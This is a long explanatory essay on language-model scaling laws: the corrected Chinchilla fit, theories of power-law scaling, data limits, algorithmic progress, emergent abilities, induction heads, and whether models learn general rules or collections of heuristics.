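DeepMind built Chinchilla to test the analysis. It had a quarter as many weights as Gopher and was trained on about four times as many tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the two models needed about the same compute. Gopher's size term was already tiny, while its data term was five times as large. Using a smaller model therefore raised the size term a little, and the extra data lowered the data term by more. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a mixed collection that included legal opinions, computer code and film subtitles. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set.

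### Correcting the constants

The published formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla used 20 and the paper's other two methods agreed with that figure. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), at the research group Epoch AI, investigated the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph.

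Their fit was

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

and it brought the best ratio back to about 20. They found two errors in the original. Hoffmann's team had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because they had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and the totals looked too small to be worth reducing further. The early stop also produced an implausibly small margin of error, one that would have required some 600,000 training runs.

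We can check the ratio by hand. With compute fixed, 1 per cent more weights means 1 per cent less text. This lowers the size term by about *a* per cent and raises the data term by about *b* per cent, so the best split is where *a* times the size term equals *b* times the data term. With the corrected constants, both products are 0.028 for Chinchilla. For Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.048, so it needed more text and fewer weights.

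The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original predictions. The change in the estimated unavoidable loss matters more for forecasting. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above this minimum under the published constants but is only 0.16 above it under the corrected ones, which reduces the estimated room for improvement by over a third.

The floor also changes the meaning of Kaplan's 11 per cent. If engineers use ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided equally between model size and training text, the corrected formula predicts that loss will fall from 1.97 to 1.92. That is less than 3 per cent of the total loss but a third of the loss above the floor, so the same improvement can look trivial or large depending on which figure a forecaster quotes.

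The Chinchilla formula is an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a new formula that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error in predicting larger models was about three times the new formula's, although the two errors were nearly equal on the most distant predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text.

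### Why the curves are power laws

A fitted curve may stop holding at any point, so it helps to know what produces it. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which differ in what they imply about features.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) give a geometric explanation of the power law in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. They assume that examples vary in d independent ways and that a network predicts well near examples it has seen. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. Error therefore falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent proportional to 1/d. In their simplest case the exponent is about 4/d, so Kaplan's exponent of 0.095 would correspond to text that varies in about 42 independent ways.

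If language varies in more ways than speech, the theory explains why performance on language improves more slowly. Networks trained on artificial data of known dimension followed the 4/d rule, but networks trained on real photographs matched it less clearly. Bahri and colleagues also found that changing the images or adding noise to them altered the exponent a lot, while merging the categories into broader ones did not. In this account, the network improves a little everywhere at once and doesn't have to learn one feature before another.

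Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead divide what a model learns into separate skills, which they call quanta. Recalling a fact is one skill and adding two numbers is another. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The model either has a skill or does not, and having it lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the skill applies.
2. Training acquires skills in order of how often they help.
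3. The k-th most useful skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).
4. After n skills, the avoidable loss comes from all the skills still missing. Adding up their shares gives a total proportional to n^−α.
5. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the avoidable loss is proportional to N^−α.

They first tested this on an artificial problem made of 500 parity tasks, some much more common than others. (Parity is the task that Sutskever found so hard to train networks on, but here each answer depended on only three bits.) Networks learned the common tasks first, and learned each task rather suddenly. Averaged over all 500 tasks, the sudden drops in loss formed a smooth power law.

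The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights a small model would adjust to predict them better. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence regardless of the numbers. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory required 1.08, which is within the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2. On most tokens, though, the loss fell gradually across several model sizes instead of dropping at one.

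The theory also predicts the effect of training data poorly. It requires the exponent for text to be α/(1 + α), which is 0.26 if we take α from the corrected Chinchilla fit, but the measured value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory is accurate for model size but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks probably learn many skills gradually and in parallel, not one at a time.

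Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look at how much room a model has for features. A language model represents each token with a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A feature is a direction in this m-dimensional space. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, and m is at most a few thousand in the models they studied, while the vocabulary alone has over 50,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to squeeze a long list of features into m numbers and then recover it, and they found two ways of coping:

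- The network can keep the m most common features and drop the rest. The loss is then the combined frequency of the dropped features, and it follows a power law only if those frequencies do.
- It can keep all the features at overlapping angles, which is called superposition. Each active feature then slightly disturbs the others. The disturbance is proportional to the square of the overlap, which averages about 1/m, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss.

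Real models appear to do the second. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, the part of the loss that depends on model size was inversely proportional to the model's width raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1. For the Chinchilla models, the exponent was 0.88. However, the study treats individual tokens as the features, and it doesn't explain why loss falls as the amount of training text grows.

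### What the theories imply about feature prioritisation

Michaud's theory nearly restates the feature-prioritisation premise. In it, models learn skills in order of how often they reduce the loss, and a larger model gets further down the same list. This supports the case for breadth, because a skill such as continuing a sequence applies in recipes, legal codes and computer programs, so it ranks above a fact about one town. But the ranking depends on how often a skill helps predict text, not on how much people value it. With an exponent of 1.083, the thousandth skill helps about 1,800 times less often than the first. If some step in scientific reasoning rarely appears in writing, a model will learn it late or never, unless developers change the data or the objective.

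Liu argues that even a small model represents every feature to some degree, and that a feature's priority affects how clearly it stands out. In Liu's experiments, common features had longer vectors that overlapped less, while rare ones overlapped more and suffered more interference. Saxe's linear networks instead dropped the weaker features when they had too few hidden units. A larger language model would then sharpen features a smaller one already represents, as well as add new ones.

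Both accounts can be true. A model might represent every word in its vocabulary with some overlap and still lack the procedure for long division, because a procedure needs several layers working together. Liu and colleagues note that their theory covers representation but not the processing that the layers do.

### What a lower loss leaves open

Scaling laws are directly relevant to how well a model assimilates data, but by themselves they do not predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. The formula's only variables are model size (N) and the amount of training data (D), and it has no term for arithmetic or chemistry.

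Gopher and Chinchilla have predicted losses that differ by less than 3 per cent, but their test scores differ by more. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. On 62 varied tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, the averages were 65.1 and 54.4. The gains were uneven across subjects, and Chinchilla scored 12 points higher in college physics but 5 points lower in college mathematics and slightly lower in formal logic. Each subject has few questions, so the lower scores may be due to chance, but no one could have predicted the results in these subjects from the loss curve.

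Scaling laws predict a model's average loss across tokens, which can hide changes in specific abilities. Michaud and colleagues found that language models predict a large share of tokens almost perfectly, so most of the average loss comes from a minority of hard ones. A new ability that matters on one token in a million barely changes the average. Liu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same loss could differ in how well they reason or respond to later training.

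### Running out of text

Growing text and weights together requires an enormous amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 1 trillion weights should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion weights on about 216 trillion. The best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute doubles it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If training text doubled every year from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, it would reach about 360 trillion by 2030. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

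The data shortage could matter even though the data term in the corrected formula is only about 0.01 with 300 trillion tokens. That term is smaller than the standard error of the formula's unavoidable loss, which is 0.03. And if Michaud's theory is roughly right, the last hundredths of the loss depend on a very large number of rare skills.

One response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla law assumes mostly new text, although Chinchilla's own training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Up to four passes through the data were almost as good as new text, but further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

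Developers can also select better text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) discuss a large comparison of training sets in which the creators of a carefully filtered web collection claimed a tenfold saving in compute. Most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that higher-quality text lowers the best number of tokens per weight. The constants in a scaling law therefore depend on the kind of data used, and improving the data changes the curve.

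Models can also write training data, but their errors may build up. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learned only from the output of the last, rare material disappeared first. In Michaud's terms, that material teaches the skills that further scaling is supposed to add. Model-written data is more promising when something outside the model checks it, for example by running code to see whether it works. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of high-quality data may be fairly easy to overcome in this way, with models learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Much of that is reinforcement learning, which the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws do not cover.

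### GPT-4.5 and pretraining in 2026

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model for chat. Many people found it disappointing for its price, and some concluded that more pretraining no longer brought worthwhile gains. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7 per cent of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 9.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason, solved 87.3 per cent.

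This was weak evidence against the scaling laws, which had always predicted small gains from large increases in compute. Showing that GPT-4.5 fell short of the laws would require comparing its loss with the predicted value, and OpenAI did not publish the loss. The comparison with o3-mini is evidence against the stronger claim that enlarging pretraining is always the best use of additional compute.

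By 2026 developers were still reporting gains, as Amodei did to Patel in February. Genewein and colleagues wrote that scaling laws had been highly predictive over a limited range, while noting cases in which simple ones break down. They thought progress might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, or might equally reach the limits of current methods by then. Using trends that Epoch AI and others had measured, they multiplied three yearly growth rates:

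- cheaper hardware, 1.5 times;
- more spending on hardware, 2.5 times;
- more efficient algorithms, 3 times.

Genewein and colleagues rounded the product, about 11, down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". If all of it went into pretraining and Kaplan's exponent still held, the loss would fall by about 11 per cent a year. They also cite a higher estimate for the algorithmic part, about 6 times a year, which Epoch AI researchers and their collaborators made in 2025 from scores on many benchmarks. These figures measure training inputs and how efficiently developers use them, so they cannot confirm that the loss still follows its old curve.

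Better data may account for much of the recent progress. Patel and J. Han argue this in a September 2026 essay, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Gundlach and colleagues cite the essay as a reason to think newer datasets could matter more than older comparisons suggest. If so, continued gains from pretraining do not come from size alone.

### How far better algorithms depend on scale

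Multiplying the three rates assumes that a better algorithm saves everyone the same proportion of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) made a similar assumption, after finding little sign that new methods had changed the exponents. The paper is the source of a widely used estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the improvements behind that number. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Moving from the older LSTM design to a transformer with all the tested improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous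 published estimates for changes they had not tested, the total factor stayed below 100.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer's loss fell more steeply with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

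A small difference in exponents is enough to make the compute saving grow with scale. Suppose the avoidable loss at compute C is C^−0.08 with the old method and C^−0.10 with the new one. The new method matches the old one's result with compute C^0.8, so the saving is a factor of C^0.2. Every hundredfold increase in C multiplies the saving by about 2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023:

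| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, dividing compute as Kaplan advised | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88 per cent of the total. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the same decade of ideas would have produced perhaps a 20-fold improvement, less than the improvement in hardware.

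These are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights. Better-tuned LSTMs might have closed some of the gap. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, which improved data might explain. But the comparison of LSTMs and transformers directly tests what the 2024 estimate had inferred from published results. It also limits the finding of Hestness and colleagues, who compared several designs but no transformers. Genewein and colleagues attribute most algorithmic progress to many small changes that add up. Gundlach's experiments make that less likely for pretraining up to 2023, because the small changes partly duplicated one another.

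The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster using the LSTM comparison could therefore predict years of rising efficiency even if nothing improved on the methods already in use.

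This supports the view that scale and new methods make each other more useful. The transformer was a new method, so its success doesn't show that enlarging the older design would have been enough. But anyone who tried it only on small models would have missed much of its advantage. Limits on compute could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the algorithms researchers have found work best at large scale, but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have found these algorithms because their employers were planning to scale up. If compute had stopped growing in 2012, they might have spent the decade looking for methods that suit small models, and nobody knows how good those methods would have been.

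## How text prediction produced many abilities

OpenAI's first three GPT models all learned by predicting the next token, but each was much larger than the last, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from a much wider range of text. Engineers had to retrain GPT-1 for every new task. GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, add numbers and unscramble words after reading a description of the task or a few examples. Because nobody trained it for those tasks, this is some of the best evidence that scaling up deep learning produces general rather than narrow AI. Researchers still disagree about what GPT-3 learned that allowed it to do them.

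### From novels to the web

| | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 100 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 7,000 unpublished books | 8 million web pages | Web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| How it took on a new task | Further training on labelled examples | A cue in the input | A description or examples in the input |

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained GPT-1 on adventure, fantasy, romance and other fiction. They then fine-tuned it for each task by adding an output layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples. GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 tests, including school exam questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It averaged 74.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.9 for the same network without pretraining. Features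 learned from novels therefore transferred to other material, but every task still needed its own labelled data.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted for. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that text this varied contains "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". For example, a page might give a French sentence followed by its English translation. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 predicted newspaper and Wikipedia text better than models trained on those collections. It also showed some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate, though much less well than specialised systems. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

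GPT-1's results suggest that generalisation developed more gradually than Amodei implied when he told Patel it began with GPT-2. Radford and colleagues also tested GPT-1 without fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, for example, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. Scores on four such tests rose steadily during pretraining, so some general ability was already developing from training on fiction alone.

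The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 also can't show that breadth was the cause, because GPT-2 had more than ten times as many weights and more than ten times as much data. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2 about the size of GPT-1, but did not compare the two in its announcement.

### Learning a task from the input

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made it easier to isolate the effect of size. They trained eight models of nearly the same design, from 125 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. They then tested the models in three ways, without changing any weights:

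- zero-shot, with only a description of the task;
- one-shot, with a description and one worked example;
- few-shot, with as many examples as fitted in the input, usually 10 to 100.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the symbols task, the model has to recover a word such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

| Task | 125 million weights, few-shot | 1.3 billion, few-shot | 13 billion, few-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot |
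|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100 | 99.6 | 76.9 |
| Removing symbols from a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 | 45.4 | 8.3 |
| Reversing a word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

GPT-3 matched or beat systems fine-tuned for the task on the trivia questions. College applicants averaged 57 per cent on the analogies, where random guessing would get 20 per cent.

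Examples helped much more on some tasks than on others. GPT-3 could answer most of the trivia questions without any, so the examples probably mostly showed it the form of the answer. On words broken up by symbols, examples raised its accuracy from 8 to 67 per cent. Few web pages can contain words broken up this way, so Brown and colleagues concluded that the model appears to learn such tasks from the input. They left open how often in-context learning involves learning something new rather than recognising a task from training.

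Larger models stored more facts and also learned more from the same examples in their input. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Giving examples as fill-in-the-blank exercises raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76 to 86 per cent but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 points.

The gains did not extend to every task. Even GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and no model could reverse words. GPT-3 reads tokens that often cover a whole word, which makes letters hard to work with, but it solved other letter puzzles 15 to 67 per cent of the time. Some test questions may also have been in the training data, since a bug stopped the team from removing them all. This seems unlikely to have affected the arithmetic results, because a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition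 problems.

### Induction heads

A transformer moves information between tokens through attention heads. At each token, a head selects relevant earlier tokens and copies information from them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. If the input is "zib 7 kol 4 zib", with each item a single token, the heads raise the probability that the model predicts "7" next.

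| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | zib | 7 | kol | 4 | zib |
| Note added by the first head | none | "follows zib" | "follows 7" | "follows kol" | "follows 4" |

1. The first head marks every token with the identity of the token before it.
2. At position 5, a second head in a later layer looks for a position marked "follows zib", and finds position 2.
3. It copies the token from there, which makes "7" the more likely continuation.

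The second head is the induction head. It uses the first head's output, so networks with a single layer cannot form one. The weights contain nothing about "zib" or "7", and the same pair of heads will continue any repeated sequence, even one of random tokens. A rule that works for any items is closer to what Constantin called a concept than to a percept. The rule is also useful in almost any text, from a recipe to a legal contract, so we would expect it early in training under the feature-prioritisation premise.

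Induction heads appear early and suddenly in training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Most of this advantage appeared in the same short period as the induction heads. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the advantage appeared at that time too, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced it. For large models they had only correlational evidence, and they presented the idea that induction heads account for most in-context learning as a hypothesis.

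That hypothesis has not held up well for few-shot tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose activity represents the task as a whole, such as giving a word's opposite. To find function vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples to obscure the task, then replace one head's activity with its average from correctly matched examples and see whether the right answer becomes more likely.

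Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and function vector heads separately from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Removing function vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models above a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced it no more than removing random heads, as long as the main function vector heads were kept. Much of the disagreement over which heads matter came from the choice of measure, because induction heads mattered more for the advantage at the 500th token.

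Many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, and none changed from function vector heads into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. Sutskever had similarly argued in 2015 that easy correlations give a network the units it needs to find subtler ones.

Some heads seem to do both jobs. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract roles instead of particular tokens. For example, if the third item in a pattern repeats the first, its role is "same as the first". These heads contribute to the model's success on such tasks, and their outputs behave like function vectors.

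### Why the last errors might require reasoning

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argues that text prediction leads to abilities like these because a network soon runs out of easy ways to improve. He gives rough figures for loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
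| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| 2 | Enough word order for sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and style, for a few sentences at a time |
| 0.7 | As much as a person knows |

Each stage of learning removes certain errors, and further improvement has to come from removing others. Once a model can spell, most of its remaining errors concern meaning. These errors matter to a reader but barely affect the model's average prediction error. Branwen's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. A model that picks the pronoun at random loses one bit, or less than 0.02 bits per character averaged over the sentence. Keeping track of who is alive, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, improves the average even less. Branwen argues that to get from 1.1 bits per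 character to 0.7, a model would have to learn thousands of things like this, including cause and effect, logic and people's motives.

A network could instead memorise the answers. Branwen concedes that this is easier at first, since the space needed for a general addition procedure could probably hold tens of thousands of separate sums. But there are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000, and 100 million ways to pair two below 10,000. Because a memorised table has to grow with the variety of the data and a procedure does not, the procedure becomes the most compact way to predict once there is enough data. Branwen applies the same reasoning to in-context learning. When the training text contains too many slightly different tasks to learn separately, the most compact solution is a general method for learning tasks.

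This is the most complete case for the breadth premise, but it describes what would lower the loss, which training may not find. Branwen himself gives several reasons for doubt, including that there may not be enough text for the subtle errors to produce a clear training signal, and that a model might use its capacity to store ever more facts and never learn to reason. Michaud and colleagues' theory that models learn skills in order of how often they help makes both problems look serious.

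### A vast collection of rules of thumb

Joar Skalse collected objections to this kind of argument in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, though he did not endorse them all and was very uncertain. He points out that even GPT-1 was better than people at guessing the next word, yet it was nowhere near human intelligence. A commenter answered that people may predict much better implicitly, while reading, than when an experimenter makes them name a word. Either way, human scores on next-word prediction are a risky threshold for deciding when a model must understand what people understand.

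Another objection is that a careless version of the scaling argument also applies to a lookup table. Given unlimited text and storage, a table of every passage and what followed it would predict text as well as anything can. The argument therefore holds only if a language model can predict that well after training on a practical amount of data.

In the comments, Skalse offers an alternative to Branwen's account. A language model might learn "a truly massive ensemble of simple heuristics" that together produce human-like text without any logic or reasoning. He compares this with a random forest, an older method that averages the answers of many small decision trees. Random forests also improve with data, but few people expect a huge one to become generally intelligent. He also compares the language model to a child who has learned that anything times 0 is 0 and that 11 times a single digit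 repeats the digit. The child can pass many arithmetic tests without knowing how to multiply.

A commenter replied that predicting some text requires doing the actual calculation. Even with the order scrambled to "= 32 44 +", a good predictor would have to add or subtract to fill in the missing number. The commenter also asked why a large enough collection of heuristics couldn't amount to intelligence. Skalse answered that the two differ in how well they handle cases unlike their training data and in how many examples they need.

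Arithmetic lets us test this, and GPT-3's results support Skalse's view. Its few-shot accuracy at addition was 100 per cent with two digits, 80 with three, about 25 with four and about 9 with five. If the model had followed the schoolbook procedure and made errors at a constant rate per digit, its accuracy would have dropped only from 80 to about 75 per cent between three digits and four. Part of the drop may come from how tokens split long numbers, which Branwen blames for some of GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic. But Brown and colleagues found that the model often failed to carry a 1, which suggests it had learned part of the procedure rather than only memorising answers.

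Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues later found something similar inside several open models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traces the models' arithmetic to what it calls a bag of heuristics. Individual units respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of every answer that fits. The correct answer is usually the one that most of these units make more likely.

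In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, one path in the model estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works out that the last digit is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two results gives 95. The model reuses the last-digit feature elsewhere, for example to work out the year of a scientific journal from its volume number, so a rule of thumb can itself be general. Skalse seems to have been right about how these models do sums, but the rules are more reusable than his comparison with a random forest suggests.

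His main example is out of date. GPT-3 could play reasonable chess but could not find its way through a maze of about five locations described in words, whereas models that write out their reasoning now solve such mazes easily. The objection is still a good one for a network that must answer immediately.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Branwen admitted that nobody could predict which abilities a given fall in loss would bring. In GPT-3, for example, few-shot accuracy at adding two-digit numbers was 12 per cent with 6.7 billion weights, 56 per cent with 13 billion and 100 per cent with 175 billion. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect such a rise.

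In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They call these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a typical graph, accuracy stays near chance over a large range of compute and then climbs steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p⁵.

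| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

A model could improve smoothly with scale while its test score seems to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on the BIG-bench tests involved just two strict scoring rules. By choosing a strict enough rule, they could make image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly too.

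This explains the shape of many curves and gives forecasters a smoother measure to follow. The jumps still matter, because a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models of different sizes at many points in training. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on a task, whether they had reached that loss through size or through more data. On some harder tests, including school mathematics problems and the MMLU exam questions, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved. The threshold remained with a smoother score.

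Du's result makes loss a better guide to a model's abilities than its number of weights, but the loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens used in that study. Researchers also have to find the threshold for each task, and they can't measure it for an ability that no model yet has.

Performance on most tasks may not follow a neat curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published results for 46 tasks and found that performance improved in a simple, predictable way on only 39 per cent of them. On the others it jumped, got worse with scale, went up and down or showed no clear trend. Minor choices, such as which text the researchers used to measure the loss, could apparently change the pattern for the same task.

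Jakub Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They predict test accuracy directly from compute, because errors build up when the loss is predicted first and the accuracy is then predicted from it. With a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, a simple power law fitted the results on several popular tests well, for models of up to 17 billion weights. The two findings are compatible, since Krajewski's team controlled the training recipe and used well-established tests, while Lourie's team covered a wider range of tasks. A company can therefore make reasonable predictions about its next model's scores on familiar tests. Predicting an ability that nobody has thought to test is much harder, and the continuation premise depends on such abilities.

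### Concepts shared between languages

Scores can't show whether a model has learned one general feature or many separate ones, so Lindsey and colleagues examined the features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and separate features put the answer into the right language. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model was using the features.

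The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which is what the breadth premise predicts. A feature that serves three languages reduces the loss on text in all three, much as a property shared by several animals moves up the ranking in Saxe's networks. Sharing features also means that something the model learns from English text can help it in French.

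The method replaces parts of the model with an approximation that people can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples are cases where the model's workings were unusually clear.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues used the board game Othello to test whether a network that predicts well has learned about the process that produced its data. They trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The researchers could still read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

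Keyon Vafa and colleagues got the opposite result with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the orbits in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they recovered were nothing like this, and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned separate rules of thumb for separate groups of cases.

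In Othello, the legal moves depend on the whole board, so a model can hardly predict them well without keeping track of the board. A planet, by contrast, follows a smooth path, and a model that has seen part of the path can continue the curve without knowing about forces. This is a problem for Branwen's argument, because removing the remaining error forces a network to learn the underlying law only if nothing simpler removes the error just as well.

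In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues followed up the experiment and showed that the failure could be avoided. They had the transformer predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing among tokens, and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole path and instead developed a representation of the forces. None of these changes required a larger network. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for, and limiting the input this way would be a poor choice for a language model, which needs the earlier text.

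In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues raise a broader doubt by comparing two small networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The other learned by gradient descent to copy the finished picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, most changes distorted the whole picture. It had stored one half of the face separately from the other and mixed unrelated parts together.

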